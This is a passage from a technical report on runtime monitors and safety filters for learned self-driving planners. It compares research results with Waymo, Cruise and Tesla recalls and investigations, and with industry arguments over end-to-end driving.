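| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes driven too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

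With the guard, collisions fell in every category, but more cars drove too slowly, and the share of routes that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score on unfamiliar routes barely changed because it penalises stalling as well as crashing. On the familiar routes of Bench2Drive, where there was less to fix, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. Most real driving is familiar, so this drawback would apply to a car on the road most of the time.

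The results for TFv6 alone on Fail2Drive come from a public leaderboard, while the researchers ran the guarded version themselves. Some of the difference could therefore come from differences in test setup.

The guard can restrict a command but cannot propose a better path. In one test, TFv6 planned a route into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car. The simulator recorded this as a timeout, but on a real road the car would be stopped in front of oncoming traffic.

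### A filter that tightens when the policy is unsure

A strict filter of this kind slows down a driver who is doing well, and a lenient one may act too late. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) adjusts the strictness to how familiar the situation is to the policy.

One study used simulated small-scale racing cars that steer by laser scan. At each step, its filter calculates h, the clearance to the track wall that would remain if the car made the best available emergency stop. The filter then lets h shrink by at most a fraction γ per step. If h is one metre, a strict filter with γ = 0.08 lets it fall no lower than 0.92 metres at the next step, while a lenient one with γ = 0.55 lets it fall to 0.45 metres.

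An autoencoder trained on the policy's own laser scans measures how familiar each new scan is. The filter becomes stricter when the autoencoder reconstructs a scan poorly. Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps per method on tracks with sharper corners than those in training, first with the grip the filter assumes and then with much less.

| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
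|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | |
| Always strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always lenient | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to familiarity | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjusted filter was as safe as the strict one and about as fast as the lenient one. All of the filters made the car much slower on the 15 laps that it completed without a filter.

Borquez and Fisac point out that the result at low grip depends on a coincidence. A laser scan contains no information about grip. The filter became strict because the sharp corners looked unfamiliar, and those happened to be where low grip was dangerous. On an icy stretch of a road the policy had driven many times, the autoencoder would detect nothing unusual and the filter would stay lenient.

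### Picking the safest of several paths

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) modifies the planner itself. Part of its method is to retrain DiffusionDrive, a diffusion policy, with penalties for leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily.

After the retrained planner generates its paths, a second stage produces variations of the top-ranked one, with changes of up to 5% in heading and speed and sideways shifts of less than a metre. It adds the second- and third-ranked paths, scores all the candidates against a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and selects the safest.

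DriveSafer reduced the number of paths with a score of zero on NAVSIM from 653 to 340 out of 12,146, and the progress score rose from 82.2 to 84.4. The guard's result was different, probably because the guard can only brake, while DriveSafer can move the path sideways.

Almost all of the gain came from staying on the road. The number of paths that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the collision score barely changed (98.2 to 98.3). This improvement is to be expected, because the method checks its candidates against a map and NAVSIM checks for the same fault. Sural and Rajkumar do not report separate results for the retraining and the selection. NAVSIM scores single paths, so the test also does not show whether the corrected paths make a whole drive safer.

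### Earlier predictors of takeovers and crashes

Researchers were training models to predict when a driving policy would fail before today's planners existed. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a camera-based driving model on recorded drives, then trained a second model to predict where the first model's output would differ from the human driver's actions. The second model could then warn the driver about scenes that were difficult for the driving model. In another early study, Fridman and colleagues ran a separate steering network beside Tesla's Autopilot and used disagreements between the two to predict when Autopilot would disengage.

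*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) uses records from BMW test cars that drove on real roads around Munich for six months in prototype autonomous mode, with a safety driver at the wheel. Kuhn extracted the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements, some by the driver and some by the car's own safety system. He added an equal number of uneventful ten-second stretches, for a total of about 14 hours.

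Three networks then learned to distinguish the two groups using three-second samples. One used the car's speed, steering and acceleration, another used camera images, and the third used the planned paths. Averaging their predictions gave the correct answer 89.1% of the time. The combined monitor predicted more than 86% of disengagements seven seconds in advance, with a false positive rate under 15%.

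Seven seconds is enough time to alert a person, unlike the probe's warning of a second or two. But half of Kuhn's data led up to a disengagement, a far higher share than in real driving. If a car disengaged once an hour and the monitor judged each ten-second stretch once, a 15% false positive rate would mean about 54 false alarms for each disengagement. The results also combine disengagements by the driver with those by the car. Kuhn considers the driver's more critical, since the car would otherwise have kept going, and suggests that future work should separate the two.

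Kuhn's method treats the car as a black box, so it could monitor either kind of policy. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) instead relies on Q-values, which only some learned policies produce. The policies it monitors learn by trial and error, and a Q-value is their estimate of the future reward of an available action. In a simulated highway task, the actions were to change lanes left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing.

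SMARLA rounds Q-values in steps of 0.2 and treats situations with the same rounded values as one, which reduced 115,730 situations to 136. A set of decision trees then estimates the collision risk from the situations the car has encountered so far. In 1,000 test drives, SMARLA predicted 40 of 59 collisions, on average about three decisions ahead. It also raised 46 false alarms (4.8% of the safe drives), so slightly fewer than half of its alarms were correct.

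The method works only if the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it does not apply directly to planners such as UniAD and Alpamayo, which output a continuous path.

### Comparing monitors for the two kinds of policy

The next table compares these designs with two from the experiments on rule-based software. The third column is inferred from how each monitor works, because none of the studies retrained a policy to test whether its monitor still worked.

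| Monitor | What it needs from the policy | After the policy changes | When it acts | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDriver, on rule-based software | Planned path and perception messages | Still works if the message format is the same | Up to several seconds ahead, within the plan | Perception errors |
| Language model that checks the scene | Nothing | Still works, but different objects may now cause trouble | While the object is in view | Failures without an odd object |
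| Structured Representation Probe | Internal vectors and recorded failures | Needs new failures and new training | One to two seconds ahead | Kinds of failure missing from its labels |
| Check of reasoning against path | Written reasoning and planned path | Still works, but the reasoning needs checking again | Before the car follows the path, if the judge is fast | Unsafe paths that match the reasoning |
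| Guard with five rules | Command, planned path and detections | Still works if the outputs are the same | At the final command | Hazards that the network and the radar both miss |
| Filter adjusted to familiarity | The policy's own observations | Needs a new autoencoder if the training data change | At each step | Dangers that look familiar |
| Kuhn's takeover predictor | Driving data and recorded takeovers | Needs new takeovers | Up to seven seconds ahead | Failures unlike earlier ones |
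| SMARLA | Q-values and recorded collisions | Needs new collisions and new training | About three decisions ahead | Dangers that leave no trace in the Q-values |

The biggest practical difference is in the third column. In a state machine, the "approach" state keeps its meaning between software versions, so a rule about it stays valid. The numbers inside a network have no fixed meaning, and retraining can change all of them. Developers would then have to collect failures of the new version before they could monitor it this way.

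Collecting failures to train a monitor becomes harder as the policy improves. TFv6 failed on about 13% of Bench2Drive routes in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, but on only 1% in those by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues. A training set of 132 routes, like the probe's, would contain about 17 failed drives at the first rate and about one at the second. Collecting failures on the road is also slow. The ones Kuhn used came from six months of test drives.

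Monitors that check the output against written rules avoid this problem and depend little on the kind of policy. REDriver and the five-rule guard both calculate how close the car is to breaking a rule and then make a small correction. Apollo's perception module routinely supplies REDriver with the positions of other cars, but the guard relies on TFv6's object detection outputs, and not every learned planner has such outputs.

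Most of these designs do not address unnecessary stops, such as a learned driver halting on a freeway for a stop sign on a billboard. The guard and the filter can hold the car back but cannot make it drive on. A check that the model's path matches its reasoning would find no mismatch if the model wrote that it was stopping for a stop sign. The probe's labels include running a stop sign but not stopping for no reason, and SMARLA's include only collisions.

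Kuhn's predictor might learn to anticipate such stops, since a safety driver would take over and the takeover would enter the training data. Only the monitor by Adejumo and colleagues is designed for this kind of mistake. It compares the car's action with what a good driver would do in the same scene, but it still needs most of a minute per clip.

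## Failures recorded on public roads

Outside researchers rarely know how a driving policy used on public roads works or can replay its failures, as they could in a simulator, so most of what they know comes from recalls and official investigations. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on a form that asks for a description of the defect, its cause, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where the car may drive.

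### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeways to its driverless cars in November 2025, starting with the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins on April 11, 2026, when a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and limited freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars respond to closures.

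On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane into active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one such drive that month, said in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and on June 8 it decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

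Waymo left the form's cause field blank, but in describing the defect it wrote that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo describes the six Phoenix entries as failures to recognise the closure, but does not say which explanation applies to each of the seven Bay Area entries.

If the software recognised the closed lane and entered it anyway, a monitor with a written rule against crossing a line of cones would have caught the mistake before the car moved. If the software never recognised the closure, a monitor that uses the same perception would have missed it too.

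Waymo addressed both possibilities by improving the recognition of construction zones and ranking them above other freeway hazards. It also made the car slow down when it might be in such a zone, which limits the harm from a late detection. Waymo installed the update between June 16 and June 29 and began to resume freeway driving on June 25, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

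The entries started again in the autumn. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Waymo listed eight between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

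Waymo tightened its operating limits on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones, according to a Reuters story on Boursorama, *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. The order stays in force until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets, and on November 19 it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It had no final fix at the end of November.

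Waymo listed 13 entries in a little over five weeks in spring and 11 in just under six weeks in autumn. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, and its June filing does not mention any from the spring ones. By autumn Waymo had more cars and had added freeway service in Austin, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen, and the June update may have helped. The June filing gives no freeway mileage, however, so the two rates can't be compared.

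Eighteen of the 24 entries came on four dates, with five on April 19, seven on May 18, three on November 5 and three on November 9, if the Burlingame cars are among the eight that Waymo listed. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 24 entries provide much less independent evidence than 24 mistakes by different human drivers would. However, a warning sent to the other cars after one entry might have prevented most of the rest.

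### Stops that ended too early

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on the Waymo school bus recall, gives the clearest account of what caused a failure. Waymo's software had long included features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. When this happened, the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

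Neither part caused trouble until the new release combined them. A test of the new prediction method alone could easily have missed the problem, because the harm came from how an older feature used the predictions. Like the billboard example, this was a system failure, although here one part did produce a wrong output. Waymo does not state whether either part was learned or written by hand.

Waymo finished installing a school bus safety fix on November 17, 2025, and recalled 3,067 cars in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the fix because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the fix was installed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the public filing does not give the total number of incidents. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars'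 behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The second November recall concerns a similar mistake. On May 8, 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The car moved forward once the junction looked clear and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain an officer's command while the officer was out of view, as reported in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The company finished updating its cars on November 6.

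In both cases, the car detected the signal to stop and stopped, but then moved before the signal had ended. A monitor using the "stop owed" variable from the stop-sign example would catch this error. The variable would turn on when the bus extends its arm or the officer signals a stop, and turn off only when the arm folds back or the officer waves the car on. The monitor would also work for a learned driver. It would depend on perception, but in these cases perception had already detected the signal.

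If the officer leaves while hidden, such a monitor never receives the release, and the car waits forever unless the monitor has a time limit or asks a person. The person can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car that had stopped behind a school bus drove on after a remote worker gave it wrong information about the scene, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*.

### A flood that the car detected

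On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads, and again leaves the cause blank.

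The car had already detected the water but responded too weakly, so neither a better flood detector nor a monitor that only raised an alarm about water would have helped. Waymo's first remedy was to use maps and weather controls to keep its cars off roads where a flood was more likely. In May it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that with floods, school buses and construction zones, Waymo kept driving after a quick fix and then had more incidents. He objects to operating limits because they require a company to track every hazard as it appears. The three entries on November 9 happened months after he wrote this, when Waymo had already tightened its limits, and they fit his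 argument well.

### Fallbacks that did harm

The best-known harmful fallback involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but still struck the pedestrian, then stopped.

The car then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) towards the kerb with the pedestrian trapped beneath it, reaching more than 7 miles per hour. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and published its technical report in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the programmed response to such a crash was to pull over so as not to block traffic.

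Pulling over after a minor scrape is sensible, and a robotaxi monitor might well trigger it, because a car stopped in its lane can cause another crash. But when a person is under the car, the only safe response is to stay still. Cruise's software detected that something had gone wrong but misidentified it, and the car injured the person further by pulling over. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash.

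The crash also shows that records of failures depend on what companies report. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

Asking remote staff for help is a gentler fallback, but it can fail when many cars do it at once. In December 2025 a fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. HeadTopics reports that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes and that at least 63 of the cars had to be retrieved by hand. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the outage produced more requests than the staff could answer. It also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

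Suppose 1,000 cars each send one help request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. About eight people can handle the load. If an outage makes every car send a request every two minutes, the company needs 250 people. Most experiments on monitors measure false alarm rates on separate drives, which would not reveal such a surge in requests across the fleet.

### Tesla, from billboards to red lights

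Elhafsi and colleagues modelled their simulated billboard and truck scenes on real recordings. In 2021 a Tesla driver posted a video of the car's display showing one traffic light after another approaching the car on a highway, because the truck ahead was carrying unlit signals. Others recorded their cars braking for a stop sign pictured on a billboard. These cases are easy to explain because a trained network detected a sign or a light, and at the time Tesla still relied heavily on hand-written code to decide how the car should respond.

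Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software reached customers in 2024. According to its release notes, a single neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. A driver must still supervise the software in privately owned cars.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving, to decide whether a possible defect deserved closer study. The investigation initially covered 2.88 million vehicles and 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua story. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Other reports describe lane changes into oncoming traffic. By December 2025 NHTSA had counted about 80 violations.

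These cases are too weak as evidence to show that failures have shifted from stopping for signs that are not real to running red lights. Drivers share videos of absurd stops because they are funny, while NHTSA looks for crashes and broken laws, so the two collections would differ even if the cars had not changed. A car may also run a red light because the network missed the light, matched it to the wrong lane, or recognised it and still produced a path through the junction.

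A separate federal investigation concerns a runtime monitor that Tesla has deployed with Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras. The monitor is meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that NHTSA has evidence that it can fail to detect the problem or warn the driver. In some crashes, the warning did not come in time. In others, the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation covers more than 3.2 million cars and began after four crashes, including one in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

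NHTSA has since moved this investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that follows a preliminary evaluation. Outsiders can learn little about how the monitor works. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

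Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reported in October that NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petition affects about 1,000 vehicles.

### Crashes per mile

These incidents occurred over many miles of driving. Waymo (2026) compared its crashes over more than 220 million driverless miles, through March 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counted every crash, regardless of fault. The first two columns of figures are Waymo's, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

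| Crashes | Reduction | Estimated crashes avoided | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 47 | About 50 | About 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 305 | About 370 | About 65 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | About 860 | About 155 |

The top row is based on about three crashes. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 82% to 99%, and even the low end would be a large improvement. The figures for single cities are much less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 1.2, but a fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

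Waymo stands to benefit from the result, and the comparison depends on how Waymo matches its detailed records with police reports and other data on human drivers. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in Waymo's announcement that the methods were designed with close attention to this problem and that the consistent results across cities supported the conclusion. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per million miles fell.

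This comparison and the recalls measure different things. Waymo's data end on March 31, eleven days before the first construction zone entry, and an entry without a collision would not have counted anyway. The company had carried passengers on freeways for less than five months by then, so most of the 220 million miles come from ordinary streets. The total also spans many software releases. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that a change to the planning software should restart the count, and the school bus failure shows why, since it arrived with a single release.

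A self-driving car can crash far less often than human drivers do and still make mistakes that few of them would make. A monitor designed only to prevent collisions would not have flagged most of the incidents that led to Waymo's recalls. Similarly, the collision monitors that Tsai and Hariri tested caught none of the faults in their simulated missions.

### Which causes are known

The table sorts the cases by where the cause lies, as far as the public record goes.

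| Case | Explanation on record | Rules, learned parts or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Missed the closure, or gave priority to other hazards | Unknown |
| Waymo, flooded road | Detected the water but did not stop | Unknown |
| Waymo, school buses before the fix | New prediction method triggered an older feature | Cause traced, but the type of each part is unknown |
| Waymo, school buses after the fix | One error by a remote worker, the rest under review | Unknown |
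| Waymo, police hand signal | Did not keep the stop command | Unknown |
| Waymo, power outage | Too many requests to remote staff | Rules for asking for help, and too few staff |
| Cruise, pedestrian | Misjudged the crash, then pulled over | Fallback was a rule, type of crash detector unknown |
| Tesla, billboards and truck | Detected a pictured sign or unlit lights as real | Learned perception |
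| Tesla, traffic violations | Under investigation | Unknown |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Monitor failed to warn in time | Unknown |

The failures with known causes are probably not representative of the rest. A wrong response to a billboard is easy to trace because the detection appears on a screen, and Cruise paid for a detailed outside analysis only after a serious injury. Failures inside a large network may be harder to explain. If so, learned components would account for a larger share of the unexplained failures than of the explained ones.

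Companies also decide much of what becomes public. Crashes are partly an exception, because NHTSA requires companies to report them. One such report led the agency to investigate a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Near misses and incidents involving closed lanes have no comparable reporting, and become public through passengers' videos, police, school districts or the company itself. Koopman notes that Waymo's recalls for floods, buses and construction zones all followed prominent news stories, though each problem had begun weeks or months earlier. Problems that never reached the news may be missing from the record.

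Koopman also asks whether Waymo's fixes keep failing because the company has switched to end-to-end learning. The question is reasonable because retraining a network does not change a single behaviour as cleanly as editing a rule does. But Waymo's cars combine a learned driver with other software, and the school bus recall shows that changing one part can disrupt another. The filings do not give enough detail to distinguish between these explanations.

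Waymo left the cause field blank in the school bus filing too, but its description of the defect named the release, the change and the feature that reacted to it. An engineer can tell from this which behaviour to test after the next update. Nobody outside the company can yet do the same for the 24 freeway entries, so better filings would help a great deal.

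## How developers pair a learned driver with an independent checker

Waymo and the chip company NVIDIA both describe a learned model that drives and a separate component that checks it, much like the switching design of runtime assurance. Neither description includes the share of dangerous errors that the checker catches, although the car's safety depends heavily on it.

### Waymo's validation layer

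According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, sensor readings become a path in four steps:

1. One part of the model combines camera, laser and radar readings into a list of objects and a set of embeddings.
2. A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini assesses rare scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lane may be physically clear, but this part can prompt the car to turn around.
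3. A decoder uses both results to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths.
4. A separate validation layer in the car checks those paths.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes the last step, a layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is itself AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

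Waymo does not say in either post how often the layer rejects a path, what the car does after a rejection, or how much of the checking is learned. A learned checker can judge situations that are hard to cover with rules, but it is much harder to verify than the simple backup controllers used in runtime assurance.

It is also unclear how independent Waymo's validation layer is. The decoder that generates the paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so at least some of the checker's information seems to come from the model it checks. If the model's first step missed a row of cones, the decoder could generate a path into a closed lane and signals that wrongly support that path. This is one possible explanation for the freeway entries that led to Waymo's recalls. Waymo may well also process sensor data separately for the layer, but it has not described doing so.

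### NVIDIA's parallel safety stack

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the company's safety system, Halos, as pairing the Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", but doesn't explain what they check. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the Mercedes-Benz CLA as running an end-to-end driving system alongside a conventional safety stack, which provides redundancy in sensing, planning and carrying out the plan. A stack with its own sensing should share fewer faults with the learned driver than a checker that relies on the driver's detections.

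Self Driving Cars 360 describes the Halos guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. Such functions always give the same output for the same input, so engineers can analyse them in ways they cannot analyse a large network. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* also mentions a "policy and safety evaluator". This may be the component that chooses between Alpamayo and the conventional stack, but the article does not explain it.

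Outside assessors have examined parts of the system. The CLA was the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, which also tests emergency braking and lane keeping. The certification companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland assessed NVIDIA's engineering processes and the safety of its electronics. These results are good evidence about the car and NVIDIA's engineering, but they don't measure how many of the learned driver's bad paths the safety stack would stop.

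### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in August 2026 that "pure end-to-end systems" are not safe enough for a fleet as large as Waymo's (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). He argued that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, cannot try again. Waymo uses "pure" to describe a network that turns raw sensor data into driving commands with no intermediate structure that other software can check.

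Waymo's model also trains end to end, so it could count as an end-to-end system under Guan and colleagues' definition. The companies' main disagreement is over what should check the network's output before the car acts on it. Waymo has a commercial interest in the answer, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with many years of testing.

**Wayve**, a London company that licenses driving software to carmakers, sees rules as part of the problem. Its vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, says in TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026) that a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. Alex Kendall, the chief executive, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that systems combining rules with end-to-end learning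 often get "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost. As evidence, he cites how well Wayve's system adapts. It drove in more than 500 cities in a year, and after moving from Britain to the United States it needed only hundreds of hours of data to come within 10% of its best performance. These results show that the system copes with new places, but they are little evidence about errors that occur once in many thousands of miles.

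Kendall does not think more data alone will remove hallucinations, and wants the architecture to be safe by design. Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the traffic around it and identifies safe paths. The map and the path could share faults if the same network produces both, and Wayve has not said whether it does. Wayve also favours combining cameras with radar and laser scanners for driverless cars. A human still supervises the rides that Wayve launched with Uber in London in September (Wayve, 2026). Nissan plans to use the software, but its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

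**Tesla** trains one network from camera images to controls. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argues that such a network can learn judgements that are hard to code, such as when it is acceptable to enter an empty oncoming lane briefly. This is a good argument against a crude checker, because a flat rule against the oncoming lane would block that manoeuvre even when it was sensible. Elluswamy describes tools for interpreting the network and a simulator for testing new versions, but he doesn't mention a separate component that checks each path in the car.

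**Waabi**, which develops self-driving trucks and robotaxis, is closer to Waymo than the "end-to-end" label suggests. Waabi's *Redefining safety* describes a driver that is trained end to end but "fully interpretable", with redundant hardware and software, and a fallback to the least risky manoeuvre after a fault. In an earlier interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, the company rejected "black box" AI driving because nobody can explain or verify it. The fallback should work well when a sensor breaks, but Waabi does not explain what would trigger it when the network assigns high confidence to a bad path.

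Rivals doubt that any end-to-end system will remain purely learned. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, expects developers to add rules to the output, for example to make a car stop fully at stop signs when the human drivers it learned from rolled through them. Mobileye's *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* argues that end-to-end learning might reach a few hours between failures, and that each further tenfold improvement gets harder. That estimate predates current systems, and Mobileye sells a competing design.

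None of these arguments includes error rates for a learned driver with and without a checker. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that neither kind of technology is clearly safer, though end-to-end systems should be faster to develop.

### The arithmetic of a second component

Suppose a learned driver makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, or 100 per million miles. If a checker misses 1% of these errors, one gets through per million miles.

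Pairing a learned driver with an independent checker also seems to make testing much easier. To show with 95% confidence that a car makes fewer than one dangerous error per million miles, a company needs about 3 million miles without one. If it tests the parts separately, the driver must complete about 30,000 error-free miles, and the checker must catch all of about 300 driver errors.

This works only if the checker catches every kind of error equally well. Suppose the driver makes 100 errors per million miles, and five of them come from perception faults that also stop the checker from detecting the error. Those five get through however good the checker is otherwise. It also misses 1% of the other 95, so about six errors per million miles get through in total.

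| Errors that blind the checker too | Other errors the checker misses | Errors that get through per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 2.5% | 1% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 1% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 5.1 |

In the last row, making the checker ten times better at the other errors barely reduces the errors that get through, while halving the shared faults removes about two fifths of them. Separate sensors for the checker may therefore be a better investment than better checking rules. The driver and the checker may still share faults if both use the same outdated map, or if engineers left the same situation out of both the training data and the rules.

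A test has to include these faults to measure them. This checker would miss about 18 of 300 typical errors, but only about three if a simulator gave it the exact positions of everything nearby.

The same arithmetic applies to a human supervisor. In *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026), Wayve executive Kaity Fischer says that supervised rides build the safety case for removing the supervisor. But a record of few crashes measures the software and the supervisor together. If the supervisor catches 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, removing the supervisor makes uncaught errors 100 times as frequent, unless another checker catches as many. The number of times the supervisor had to step in would be much better evidence.

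### When training the driver weakens the monitor

Another problem with the multiplication is that the checker's miss rate depends on the driver. For this reason, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call the saving in testing "illusory" in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, where they also simulate how bad the problem could get.

The driver was a neural network that learned by trial and error in CARLA. The monitor was ordinary code that used a laser scanner to estimate how quickly objects ahead were approaching, and it braked if the car would otherwise be unable to stop in time. The researchers saved the driver at five stages of training and ran each version on 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds.

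They first ran every trip without the monitor. They then replayed each crash exactly and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and that lucky escape would have counted as a crash the monitor prevented. The coverage in the table is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

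| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | First | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

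In heavy traffic, the fifth version caused 26% fewer crashes than the second when it drove alone, but 18% more with the monitor. Over 1,000 kilometres, the second version would cause 690 crashes and the monitor would prevent about 518 of them, leaving 172. The fifth would cause 510 and the monitor would prevent 306, leaving 204. Between the two versions, training removed about 212 crashes that the monitor could prevent and added about 32 that it could not.

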